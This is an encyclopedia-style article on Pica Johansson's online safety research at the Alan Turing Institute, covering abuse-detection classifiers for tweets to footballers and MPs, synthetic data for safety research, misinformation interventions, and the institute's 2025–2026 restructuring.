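# Pica Johansson: online safety research at the Alan Turing Institute

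## Johansson's career and the Turing's online safety team

Pica Johansson is a researcher who worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Their publications there, which run from 2022 to 2024, deal with online harms such as abuse, threats, stalking and misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not it is meant to deceive). Some of the papers test software that detects abuse. Others compare ways of countering misinformation, or report surveys of the harms people in the UK have encountered online and how they protect themselves. Johansson wrote all of them with colleagues.

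Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 gives online platforms duties to protect their users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act also requires Ofcom to write guidance for technology companies on reducing harm to women and girls, as Stevens, Enock and colleagues (2024) note in *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, a survey paper that Johansson co-wrote.

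### Career

Only a few points in Johansson's career have dates. The earliest is August 2022, when the Turing and Ofcom announced a study of Twitter abuse aimed at Premier League footballers, with Johansson as one of nine authors. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022), from that December, lists Johansson in the Turing's public policy programme, with a Turing email address.

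*Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024) gives Johansson's job title as "Research Associate in the Online Safety team". The report came out in February 2024 as a preprint (a paper released before or without journal publication). The text seems to have been written earlier, because it refers to 2024 as the future, so the job title may describe Johansson's position in 2023.

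Two other preprints from early 2024 also list Johansson at the Turing: *Cheap Learning*, by Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, and the survey paper by Stevens and colleagues, which came out in March. Neither establishes when Johansson left, because academic papers often give the institution where an author did the work, even if the author has since moved, and the survey's fieldwork took place in June 2023.

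None of these papers gives Johansson's education or the dates they joined and left the Turing, and it is unclear what they have done since. Their entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Pica Johansson*, listed nothing later than March 2024 when it was updated in October 2025. This is weak evidence about their later career, because the entry also omits the football report and would probably miss other policy work.

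### The institute and the team

The Turing dates from 2015 and has its headquarters in the British Library in London. Research councils, universities and other partners fund it. In May 2018, the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018) announced that Margetts, a former director of the Oxford institute, would run a new Turing programme on data science and AI for public policy. The programme's staff worked with policymakers on using data to improve public services and on the ethics of doing so.

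The online safety team sat inside this programme. In a submission to Ofcom, the Alan Turing Institute (2022) described a team working on online hate, harassment, extremism and misinformation through three workstreams:

- **Data-centric machine learning.** The team built software to flag and rate toxic content, and examined the weaknesses of such software.
- **The Online Harms Observatory.** This mapped how common harmful content and activity are, and how they affect people.
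- **Policymaking for Online Safety.** Here the team studied the difficulties of keeping people safe online and supported the design of ethical responses.

Johansson's publications relate to all three workstreams. The abuse-detection papers fit the first, the surveys resemble the work of the Observatory, and the misinformation review and the synthetic data report are closest to the third. These matches are inferred from subject matter, as the Turing did not match named staff to workstreams in the submission.

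By 2026 public policy was no longer one of the Turing's main research areas. The change began after a 2024 review of the institute, when the Turing consulted on concentrating its work on fewer projects. Margetts directed the public policy programme until June 2025, according to Pearson's interview with her, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. In July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to tell the institute to refocus on defence and national security. The following month UnHerd (2025) reported that staff were protesting against cuts to projects in "areas such as online safety and health inequality". The article is an opinion piece that sides with Kyle, and the cuts it describes do not necessarily mean that the online safety team had closed.

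The departure of both co-directors of the public policy programme suggested that it might close, and in September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about its "potential closure". Lord Vallance, the minister who replied, neither confirmed nor denied it. He said that the institute is independent and was handling its consultations internally (*Alan Turing Institute*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). A month later the Turing launched a new research programme centred on defence, national security, health and the environment (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). Computer Weekly reported that the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects because they did not fit the new direction.

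Pressure in the same direction continued in 2026, when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, published the results of a midterm review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The reviewers recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and judged the institute's value for money "not yet satisfactory". By 30 November that verdict had improved to "positive progress", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).

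The Turing's own web pages fit this account. An October 2026 job advert in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists the institute's strategic areas as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The public policy programme still had an impact page in 2026, but the newest dated item on it was from February 2025. The institute's research portal page *Helen Margetts* lists the programme as one of her past affiliations. The programme has very probably wound down, and the online safety team with it, but the sources include no formal announcement or end date for either.

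### Collaborators and publications

Jonathan Bright led the online safety team and a second Turing team on AI for public services. Before that he was an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and an editor of the journal *Policy & Internet*, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jonathan Bright*. He is the only person who co-wrote all seven of Johansson's preprints listed on dblp.

Florence Enock shared first authorship of the misinformation review with Johansson. Enock also worked on all three survey preprints, as first author of one and joint lead author of another with Francesca Stevens. Stevens contributed to the other two survey preprints and to a preprint on detecting abuse. Besides directing the programme, Margetts co-wrote the football report, the misinformation review and the three survey preprints.

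Bertie Vidgen was first author of the football report. National College's *Dr Bertie Vidgen* describes him as a Turing research fellow in online harms who had published widely on online hate, misinformation and extremism. He had left by December 2022, when the author notes to the misinformation review listed him as affiliated with a company called Rewire and formerly of the online safety team.

| Date | Title (shortened) | Johansson's place among the authors |
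|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players* (report) | Third of nine |
| December 2022 | *How can we combat online misinformation?* | First of seven, equal with Enock |
| 2023 | Survey report on online harms, cited as "Enock et al." | Not confirmed |
| July 2023 | *DoDo Learning* | Sixth of nine |
| January 2024 | *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology* | Third of five |
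| January 2024 | *Cheap Learning* | Sixth of seven |
| February 2024 | *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* | Fifth of seven |
| February 2024 | *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data* | First of five |
| March 2024 | *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men* | Sixth of eight |

The seven works other than the football and survey reports are the dblp preprints. Journals may since have published some of them. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but Johansson's name comes first on two works, a literature review and a policy report, and sixth on the machine-learning papers.

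### The 2022 submission to Ofcom

In 2022, while the Online Safety Act was still a bill, Ofcom called for evidence on how it should regulate. The Turing's reply, dated September 2022, is the fullest statement of the institute's position on online safety from Johansson's time there. It lists no authors, and its opinions are the institute's. Johansson's name appears in a footnote citing the football report, but that does not make them an author of the reply.

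The Alan Turing Institute told Ofcom that AI and data science could help with online safety but were no "silver bullet". It explained that platforms must identify illegal content accurately before they can act against it automatically, and many models still struggled to do so. Automated moderation also performed significantly worse in languages with little training data. The Turing therefore advised platforms to treat automatically flagged content as "potentially illegal" and to be cautious about any measure that depends on such flags.

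Deleting everything that software flags is risky if the software cannot settle the hard cases. The Turing thought that removing posts and banning users had reduced harmful content, but with possible harm to free speech and endless disputes over borderline material. It suggested that platforms make more use of milder, "second level" measures, such as prompts that can make people pause before they post, warning labels that cover a post but let readers click through, and ranking systems that show a post to fewer people without removing it.

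The quantitative evidence offered for these measures was limited. Twitter's internal research found that a prompt to read an article before sharing it raised readership by 40%. A Facebook employee said that warning labels had reduced sharing of Donald Trump's misinformation posts by around 8%, though the Turing doubted that this figure would apply in other settings.

Platforms also depend on users to report, or "flag", harmful posts. The Turing relied on an experiment by Naab and colleagues, who showed participants a mock news site with an offensive comment under an article. Participants who received more information about how to report comments were more likely to flag it, though the effect was weaker when the comment attacked a social group instead of individuals. The Turing therefore recommended that platforms explain their rules and reporting tools as fully as they can, but cautioned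 that the experiment covered only one kind of site. It also warned that people can abuse the tools, as when a conservative group organised its members to flag LGBTQ+ groups on Facebook.

Molina and Sundar had found that people trusted a moderation system more when they could see how it classified posts. But people who trust a system don't necessarily use it, and the Turing acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether openness, including about what happens to users' reports, leads to more flags or better ones.

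Its case for transparency did not rest on flagging alone, however. Regulators and researchers need data to judge whether a platform's systems work, and the Turing set out in some detail what platforms should report:

- how much content they act on before anyone sees it, and how much only after users flag it;
- how many posts or accounts they restore after a mistaken removal, and how many harmful ones they miss at first;
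- the percentage of harmful content they have taken down, plotted against the time since someone posted or flagged it, much like a graph of radioactive decay;
- every edit to their terms of service, since the planned law relied on platforms enforcing their own rules.

The Turing wanted these figures broken down by type of harm and by medium, in a standard machine-readable format, so that Ofcom could compare companies. It also supported access for independent researchers. Its one exception to openness was that platforms should disclose the known weaknesses of their moderation systems only to Ofcom, because publishing them would help people get around the rules.

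The Turing acknowledged a risk in its own proposal, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If Ofcom asked how many posts a platform had removed, the platform might remove too many. The number of restored posts is a partial check, because needless removals should raise it. But this works only if users learn that a post has been removed and can contest the decision, so the check depends on the strong appeals processes that the submission separately calls for.

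The Turing also asked for figures over several periods, such as quarterly and annually, because a short spell of unusually heavy abuse could distort a single report. As evidence, it cited the football study, in which peaks of abuse on Twitter coincided with events offline.

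## Detecting abuse with machine learning

Social media carries far more posts than people could read, so platforms and researchers use software to look for abuse. This is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "abusive" and "not abusive". Most of the classifiers in Johansson's papers start from a language model that has learned general patterns from a huge body of text. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples that people have labelled. Labelling is slow and expensive, and can distress the people who do it. Much of this research is therefore about how few labelled examples a classifier needs, and whether a classifier built for one group of targets works for another.

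### The football study

Ofcom commissioned the study of abuse aimed at Premier League footballers. The report lists Johansson, Yi-Ling Chung, Hannah Rose Kirk and Angus Williams as equal contributors after Vidgen, and Johansson as the contact for questions.

For *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players*, Vidgen, Chung and colleagues (2022) followed 618 players for 165 days, from the start of the season on 13 August 2021 to the winter break on 24 January 2022. They collected tweets that tagged a player, along with direct replies to players' tweets, but left out longer reply chains, which often tag a player without addressing him. This gave them 3.4 million tweets, or 2.3 million after they removed those that had no text or were not in English.

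The team counted a tweet as abusive if it "threatens, insults, derogates, dehumanises, mocks or belittles a player". Sarcasm and jokes could qualify. Substantive criticism of a player's actions went into a separate category, and the remaining tweets were positive or neutral. Abuse was often hard to distinguish from criticism. One of the report's invented examples tells a player to shut up, then calls him a "dummy" and an "overrated diver", and the team thought either label could be justified.

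Three to five crowd workers labelled each of 13,500 tweets. Two of the study's authors reviewed the doubtful ones, including every tweet on which the crowd workers disagreed about abuse. Nearly half the tweets in each round needed this expert review.

The team set aside 3,000 randomly chosen tweets to test the finished classifier and another 1,000 to tune it. They first trained it on 3,000 more, half of them random and half containing words from a list of profanities and identity terms. They then ran three rounds of active learning, a method in which the current classifier helps determine what people label next. In each round the team selected 2,000 tweets, some at random, some that the classifier could not classify with confidence, and some unlike its earlier training examples. People labelled them and the team retrained the classifier. This method is meant to avoid paying people to label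 thousands of obviously friendly tweets that would do little to improve the classifier.

The last 500 training examples were adversarial, meaning that annotators tried to write text that a person would label correctly but the classifier would get wrong. Hate speech software can misclassify a sentence like "I hate the black tiles in my kitchen". The team focused this round on weaknesses it had already noticed, such as abusive emoji and abuse directed at someone other than the player.

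### How good was the classifier?

Accuracy, the share of tweets that a classifier labels correctly, is misleading when abuse is rare. In the football test set, 96.6% of the tweets were not abusive, so a program that never flagged anything would be 96.6% accurate without finding any abuse.

Two other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive tweets that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

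F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the abusive and non-abusive classes. The program that never flags anything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.966 on the non-abusive class, so its F1 there is about 0.98. It finds no abuse, so its F1 on the abusive class is 0 and its macro-F1 is about 0.49.

The study's finished classifier scored 0.82, while Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored 0.70 on the same tweets. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that part of the gap arose because Perspective is a general tool that had not been trained on any of the football data.

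Even a classifier that scores 0.82 can make many mistakes. Almost any reasonable classifier scores close to 0.99 on the non-abusive class, so the F1 for abuse itself must have been around 0.65. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the classifier's flags would have been false alarms, and it would have missed about a third of the abuse.

### Who received the abuse, and who sent it

The classifier flagged 59,871 of the 2.3 million tweets (2.6%) as abusive. Of the 618 players, 418 (68%) received at least one abusive tweet, but 12 players received half of all the abuse. Cristiano Ronaldo received the most abusive tweets, 12,520, but they made up only 2.2% of all tweets sent to him, compared with 14.9% for Harry Maguire.

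The two worst days also show the difference between the number of abusive tweets and their share of all tweets. On 27 August 2021, when Ronaldo's return to Manchester United became public, players received 3,961 abusive tweets, the highest number of the period, but there were so many tweets that day that the abusive share was slightly below average. On 7 November, when Maguire apologised for the team's performance, 10.6% of tweets to players were abusive.

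Of the 44,907 accounts that sent abusive tweets, 82% sent only one, and most of the abuse did not come from a small group of persistent offenders.

The report also states that one in 14 players received abuse every day. This probably describes an average day, on which 47 of the 618 players received at least one abusive tweet. The players affected may have differed from day to day.

When the researchers labelled the test set by hand, they found abuse in 103 of 2,976 tweets, or 3.5%, compared with the classifier's 2.6%. They report both percentages but do not explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to account for all of it, because a sample of that size would contain about 77 abusive tweets if the true rate were 2.6%. The classifier probably missed more abusive tweets than the number of harmless ones it flagged. If the hand-labelled rate holds for the whole collection, players received about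 80,000 abusive tweets.

The figures for racist, homophobic and other identity-based abuse are less reliable. The team had no classifier for these attacks, so it searched the flagged tweets for 114 identity terms and slurs, at least one of which appeared in 8.6% of them. This search misses attacks that don't use the listed words and can count tweets that mention an identity without attacking it.

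The study was also limited to men's football and tweets in English. It could not include direct messages, which earlier research had found people often use for attacks. The labellers saw each tweet without the conversation around it, which made it even harder to tell criticism from abuse.

That August, Vidgen and Williams (2022) wrote a first-person article about the findings for The Conversation, *Nearly 70% of Premier League footballers are abused on Twitter*, without Johansson. They argued that platforms should carry most of the responsibility for cleaning up their services. They wanted platforms to promote non-abusive content, give practical support to heavily abused players, and make more use of "properly governed" machine learning to act against abuse automatically. They also asked fans to report any abuse they see. In its submission to Ofcom a month later, the Turing was more cautious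 about automatic action, and the classifier's likely error rate supports that caution.

### From footballers to politicians

Vidgen and colleagues warned that their classifier might perform poorly on other targets, such as members of parliament (MPs). In *DoDo Learning* (2023), Williams, Kirk and colleagues tested how well such classifiers transfer across domains (football and politics) and demographics (men and women), the two words shortened in the title.

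The team collected 28,000 tweets, 7,000 for each of four groups: male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs. Annotators labelled each tweet positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The team then fine-tuned the same type of language model on different combinations of groups and tested it on all four. These are the macro-F1 scores for models trained on two groups:

| Trained on | Score on the same groups | Score on the other groups |
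|---|---|---|
| Footballers, both genders | 0.654 | 0.576 (MPs) |
| MPs, both genders | 0.682 | 0.560 (footballers) |
| Men, both professions | 0.718 | 0.724 (women) |
| Women, both professions | 0.722 | 0.690 (men) |

A model trained on men did just as well on women, and the reverse cost little. Moving between football and politics cost much more. (These scores average over four categories, so they are not comparable with the football study's 0.82.)

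In random samples, about 13% of tweets to male MPs and 12% of those to female MPs were abusive, compared with 3% for male footballers and 1% for female footballers. Around half the tweets to MPs were critical, while most of those to footballers were positive.

Some of the drop between professions could also reflect who labelled the tweets. Crowd workers labelled the footballer tweets and struggled with the task, so the team used a small trained group for the MP tweets. Agreement between annotators was 0.50 for footballers and 0.67 for MPs on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

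The remedy took fairly little new data. Williams and colleagues took models trained on one group and added tweets from another. In almost all cases, 125 new tweets improved the model notably, and going beyond 500 usually helped little. Variety also mattered more than volume. With 3,000 training tweets, a model trained only on male footballers scored 0.676 across all four groups, and one trained on an even mix of male footballers and male MPs scored 0.708. Increasing the data for a model trained on all four groups from 3,000 tweets to 12,000 raised its score only from 0.701 to 0.731.

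### Training on little data, or none

*Cheap Learning* tested how well a classifier can do with almost no labelled examples. Castro-González and colleagues wrote it for social scientists, who rarely have the money to label thousands of texts. They used 115,864 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 11.7% of which contained a personal attack, and drew training sets of 16 to 1,024 comments. They repeated the test on film reviews.

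The paper compares three cheap techniques with two older statistical methods:

- **Weak supervision** replaces some hand-labelling with rules of thumb. One rule marked extremely long comments as attacks, because some abusers repeat a phrase until they reach the character limit.
- **Transfer learning** fine-tunes an existing language model on a small number of examples, as the football study did on a larger scale.
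- **Prompting** puts the task to a language model as a question, such as "Does this text contain abuse?" The team fine-tuned smaller models to answer it, and put it to OpenAI's GPT models with no training examples at all, which is known as zero-shot prompting.

When attacks made up half of both the training and the test data, the choice of method made little difference. The older methods reached a macro-F1 of about 0.8 with roughly 150 examples, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored around 0.9 without any examples.

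With attacks at their natural rate, Naïve Bayes, one of the older methods, scored below 0.5 at every size of training set, about the same as a program that never flags anything. Transfer learning did best overall, but GPT-4 scored about 0.8 without training. Balancing only the training data helped most methods reach 0.7 to 0.8 after a few hundred examples, but someone has to read a great many ordinary comments to find enough attacks.

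GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had fairly close macro-F1 scores, but GPT-3.5 was much more prone to predict a category too often. A researcher who used GPT-3.5 to estimate how common abuse is could get the wrong answer despite its respectable score.

The GPT results may also be too high because both datasets were public, and the models could have seen the test examples, with their labels, during training. Castro-González and colleagues checked for this by collecting newer film reviews, on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still scored between 0.87 and 0.94. They describe no such check for the Wikipedia comments.

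### Synthetic data

Another way to address the shortage of labelled examples is to create them. The researchers on the football study had done this by hand in their adversarial round. In their 2024 report on synthetic data, Johansson and colleagues considered data generated by algorithms. The report reviews other people's research and makes recommendations, but contains no new experiments.

The case for synthetic data is strongest where real examples are rare or dangerous to handle. Researchers generated a million examples of hate speech, far more than existing datasets held, and classifiers trained with them detected more real hate speech. Others produced 274,000 entries to cover implicit toxicity, which is hard to collect at scale. Synthetic text can also expose bias. One team rewrote tweets with features of African American English to test how a toxicity detector handled them. For violent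 or illegal images, synthetic substitutes could let developers train detection systems while only authorised specialists handle the originals.

Privacy is a less certain benefit of synthetic data. A generator can reproduce fragments of the real data it was trained on. Making its output less like that data lowers the risk but makes the output less useful. Leaks are also hard to measure in text, since two sentences can reveal the same thing without sharing any words. Johansson and colleagues noted that few online safety projects gain much from the privacy advantage anyway, because their material is too sensitive to share freely for other reasons.

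Abusers can also use a model that generates realistic abuse. The report gives the example of a model that a researcher trained on the forum 4chan and then deployed there, where it produced around 15,000 posts in a day. The synthetic data may also be flawed, because generators can carry over biases from their own training and cannot predict how real abuse will change. Models that train repeatedly on synthetic text can suffer "model collapse", in which their output gradually becomes less like real data.

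Johansson and colleagues thought the benefits could outweigh these risks if teams use the data responsibly. Their main conditions were:

- Before generating anything, explain why existing data will not do, define the intended use, and plan storage and evaluation.
- Record where the data came from, and avoid using synthetic data to generate more synthetic data.
- Choose privacy tests that suit the type of data, and check both the generator and its output for bias.
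- Share the results only with trusted parties who have a legitimate need for them.
- Be cautious about using synthetic data to train models, even when it makes up only part of the training set.

These precautions are sensible, but the report leaves readers to make many of the hard judgements. For instance, it gives no threshold for acceptable leakage and acknowledges that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

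### Abuse detection in 2026

The models in these papers are now several generations old. Castro-González and colleagues expected larger language models to improve on their results. They also thought other methods might become redundant, but this had not happened for abuse detection by late 2026.

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that answers set questions about a text without any training, with the original papers' methods on 46 test sets from published language research. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of them. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, Jev scored 55.6, compared with 64.0 for the published method (macro-F1, out of 100).

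The most common problem was that annotators had followed rules that a label's name did not convey. In one hate speech dataset, they used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev took the label literally and applied it to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Whether "overrated diver" in the football study counts as abuse also depends on a convention that someone has to set. Labelled examples are a good way to convey such conventions. Across a range of tasks, Šuppa and Kopčan found that fine-tuning an open model on 500 labelled examples typically closed 97% of the gap.

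Other papers differ on how well prompting works. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, reports that large commercial models often agree with human moderators about explicit toxicity, and can match fine-tuned specialist models when the prompt includes a few examples. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that examples in the prompt did not help a much smaller model, while fine-tuning clearly did. The fine-tuned version also generally did better on kinds of hate speech left out of its training, which is encouraging for the transfer problem that *DoDo Learning* identified. Model size may explain the difference between the two papers' results. Prompting a large model is now a reasonable way to find open insults, but a project with its own definition of abuse still has good reason to label some data.

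Perspective, the football study's benchmark, will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Once it closes, nobody will be able to rerun the comparison behind the 0.70 score.

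### Football's response in 2026

Abuse of footballers has continued, and in February 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced a working group with the UK Football Policing Unit, the Football Association (FA), the main leagues, the players' union and the anti-discrimination charity Kick It Out. The group shares information about online abuse to support criminal investigations and inform Ofcom's work under the Online Safety Act. Days after the announcement, police were investigating four reports of abuse of top-flight players from a single weekend, according to RTÉ's *UK police probe racist abuse of four Premier League players* (2026).

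The partners began a pilot for that summer's World Cup to find, remove and prosecute online hate aimed at England players and their families. According to the FA's *New pilot launched to monitor and prosecute online hate* (2026), a technology agency would detect the posts. Before the tournament, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in a letter that it would examine any evidence that they had failed to deal with illegal hate.

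Prosecution can deal with only some of the abuse measured in the 2022 study, because the study's definition included mockery and belittling, much of which is lawful. For lawful abuse, Ofcom pointed to future duties under the Act, which will require some platforms to offer features that help people manage what they see.

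## Comparing ways to counter misinformation

In December 2022, Johansson and colleagues reviewed research on ways to counter misinformation in *How can we combat online misinformation?* Johansson and Enock led the review as equal first authors. It sorts 15 kinds of intervention by when they act, and discusses how well each works and whether it is practical and ethical.

### How the team chose its evidence

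The team first looked for papers using search terms and their knowledge of established researchers' work. They considered how each intervention works, when it applies, who could best carry it out and which effect of misinformation it targets. From this they built a framework in which every intervention had exactly one place, then searched again for studies and real-world examples of each.

Johansson and colleagues call their review a "systematic overview" in its subtitle. Strictly, a systematic review follows stated rules for finding and excluding studies, so that others can repeat the search. Their framework is systematic, but they list no search terms, databases or exclusion rules, and they explain that they chose representative studies and did not aim to be exhaustive. When they call an intervention promising, they are therefore giving their informed judgement, not an average over all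 the studies. Well-known positive results may also have been more likely to be included.

*Countermeasures for Mitigating Digital Misinformation* (2023), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), is a systematic review of 588 publications. The measures researchers most often endorsed were corrective information, media literacy, content moderation and labelling, all of which appear in the Turing team's framework. IPIE found no substantial variation in results between regions, whereas Johansson and colleagues warned in their review that an intervention that works in one country may fail in another.

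### Prepare, Curb and Respond

The framework's three stages correspond roughly to the time before, during and after someone sees misinformation.

| Stage and level | Interventions | Intended effect | Who usually acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare: Educate | Media literacy courses, inoculation games | People learn to recognise misinformation well in advance | Schools, charities, governments |
| Prepare: Prime | General warnings, public awareness campaigns | People stay alert to misinformation | Governments, charities, platforms |
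| Curb: Contextualise | Fact-check labels, tiplines and self-help resources, prompts, provenance cues | People get context, or pause, before they believe or share a post | Platforms, often with fact-checkers |
| Curb: Slow | Demonetisation, downranking, delisting | Misinformation earns less and reaches fewer people | Platforms, search engines |
| Curb: Remove | Early-stage moderation, deplatforming | Posts or accounts disappear | Platforms |
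| Respond: Correct | Debunking, counterspeech | People give up false beliefs they have already formed | Charities, governments, media, individual users |

A hypothetical video claims that raw garlic makes the measles vaccine unnecessary. At the Prepare stage, long before the video exists, a school course teaches pupils to check who is behind a health claim. Some pupils also play an inoculation game, in which they spread fake news to learn tricks such as inventing an expert. The game is named after vaccination because a weak dose of manipulation should build resistance to the real thing.

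The Curb stage begins once the video appears. The platform can attach a fact-checker's verdict, or ask users to think about accuracy before they share. A provenance cue, which records where footage came from, might show that the "doctor" is from an old cookery programme. On WhatsApp, where encryption stops the company reading messages, a user can forward the video to a tipline, an account that replies with fact-checks. The platform can also stop the video earning advertising money (demonetisation), rank it lower in feeds, hide it from search results (delisting), delete it, or ban its maker (deplatforming).

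Some viewers will still believe the claim. At the Respond stage, a doctor might publish a detailed explanation of why garlic cannot replace the vaccine, and other users might engage in counterspeech by challenging the claim in the comments.

### The evidence in 2022

Media literacy courses had some of the longest-lasting results in the review. In Ukraine, the Learn to Discern programme prepared more than 400 trainers to teach 15,000 citizens. Eighteen months after their training, adults were 13% more likely to identify a fake news story correctly. They were also 25% more likely to report checking several news sources, though self-reports can be inaccurate. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested another literacy intervention in the United States and India. It helped a nationally representative US sample and a highly educated Indian one to tell mainstream headlines from false ones, but had no effect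 in a largely rural area of northern India. Several weeks later, the improvement was still measurable only in the US sample.

General warnings did much worse. Greene and Murphy (2021) gave participants four true and four false stories about COVID-19. Warning them about misinformation beforehand changed neither how truthful they rated the stories nor their plans to act on them. In an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), a general warning slightly reduced belief in false headlines, but it also reduced belief in true ones. Johansson and colleagues concluded that money for combating misinformation should go to measures other than general warnings.

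Labels on specific posts had better support. Clayton and colleagues also found that tagging a headline "disputed" or "rated false" lowered its perceived accuracy more than a general warning did, without affecting untagged headlines. But other researchers had found an "implied truth effect", in which people take a missing label as a sign that a headline is accurate. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their own experiments on accuracy prompts, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to control groups.

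The evidence on deplatforming was mixed. Jhaver and colleagues (2021) analysed 49 million tweets from the six months before and after Twitter banned three influencers, including Alex Jones. The bans disrupted discussion of the three, although a small group of supporters became more active. But after Facebook banned the conspiracy theorist David Icke in 2020, mentions of him there rose by 84% within a week. Both results can be right, since a ban may draw a burst of attention and still shrink someone's audience over several months.

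A meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues (2017) found that debunking had a weaker effect when it merely labelled a claim incorrect than when it supplied correct information. In the garlic example, "this is false" should persuade fewer people than an account of how the vaccine protects them. Even detailed debunking has limits. One real-world campaign reduced belief only among people whose belief was low or moderate to begin with, and did not change what they intended to do.

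The team found no direct test of counterspeech against misinformation. The nearest evidence was an experiment on hate speech. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted hateful content to receive empathetic, warning or humorous replies, or to a control group. Only the empathetic replies led users to delete more of their old hateful posts and write fewer new ones over the next four weeks.

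### Objections and conclusions

Education avoids the free-speech problems of moderation, but people have to volunteer for it, and courses may miss older people or give participants false confidence. Human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of posts, and their labels only help people who trust them. Users can evade delisting with coded words, and delisting can also block legitimate speech. TikTok, for example, had blocked the hashtag "holocaust" along with many conspiracy hashtags. Deplatforming leaves companies to decide who may speak.

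Johansson and colleagues therefore recommended a combination of approaches. They thought education was likely to be more efficient than correcting false beliefs later, and described debunking as "an important last defence". The review includes no direct comparison of the two, so their view is more a plausible argument than a finding.

Johansson and colleagues also noticed that researchers were paying too little attention to the measures platforms use against misinformation. Facebook claimed that downranking posts rated false cut their future views by more than 80% on average, but outside researchers rarely had the data to study such systems. The team called for more work on downranking, removal and deplatforming, more tests on real platforms, and more research outside the West.

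### The 2024 toolbox

*Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2024) draws on 81 papers to describe nine types of intervention. Six have close counterparts in the Turing framework: accuracy prompts, friction (small obstacles to sharing), inoculation, media-literacy tips, debunking, and warning or fact-checking labels. The other three are messages about social norms, credibility ratings for news sources, and lateral reading (checking a claim against other sources).

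The toolbox groups interventions by what they change. Nudges act on behaviour, boosts and education on competence, and refutation on belief. An intervention can belong to more than one group, which is an advantage over the Turing framework, where each intervention has a single place in time. For example, a fact-check label sits under Curb, but one study in the 2022 review found that labels most improved accuracy judgements a week later when people saw them after reading the headline. Sorting by time is still useful for deciding who should act and when, and *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) also organises interventions by phase, but a strict separation between stages is harder to defend.

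The Turing review is broader because the toolbox deliberately leaves out system-level measures such as downranking and demonetisation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024), an article about the toolbox, calls such measures essential too. The toolbox is better documented, with a searchable table of each study's sample, design and results. It does not compare effectiveness or assess feasibility, according to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*. The toolbox team found few long-term tests and too much reliance on evidence from the Global North, concerns that Johansson and colleagues had raised.

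Megastudies are a later approach to the comparison problem and test many interventions under the same conditions. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions on 33,233 people in the United States and found that a wide variety could help people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones. This supports the review's case for using several approaches rather than one.

### Does inoculation work outside the laboratory?

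The review's favourable verdict on inoculation games needs the most revision. Many studies of *Bad News*, the best-known game, measured whether players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. But players who had become more suspicious of everything would also give fake headlines lower ratings, an objection that the review mentioned and later work has strengthened.

The review cited an Indian study as evidence that the benefits extended beyond Western samples. In that study, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so they may have improved only because the later set was easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. The game did not improve their ability to tell true from fake headlines. The sample was too small to rule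 out a very small benefit, and a few other experiments have found one.

Unlike games, short videos can reach people who haven't sought them out. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues showed Instagram users in the UK a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation. In a later poll, 60% of viewers recognised the technique in a made-up headline, compared with 38% of a control group. The gap was still about 22 percentage points five months later. Viewers were also about three times as likely as the control group to click a link to learn more, though both rates were well under 1%. However, only 806 people answered the first poll, which had one question with two possible answers, and Instagram did not allow full randomisation.

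Recognising manipulation in a quiz is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested an inoculation video in four experiments with 3,832 participants, who scrolled through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written every post in the feed to test emotional manipulation. Adding other kinds of manipulation, or using real tweets, removed the effect.

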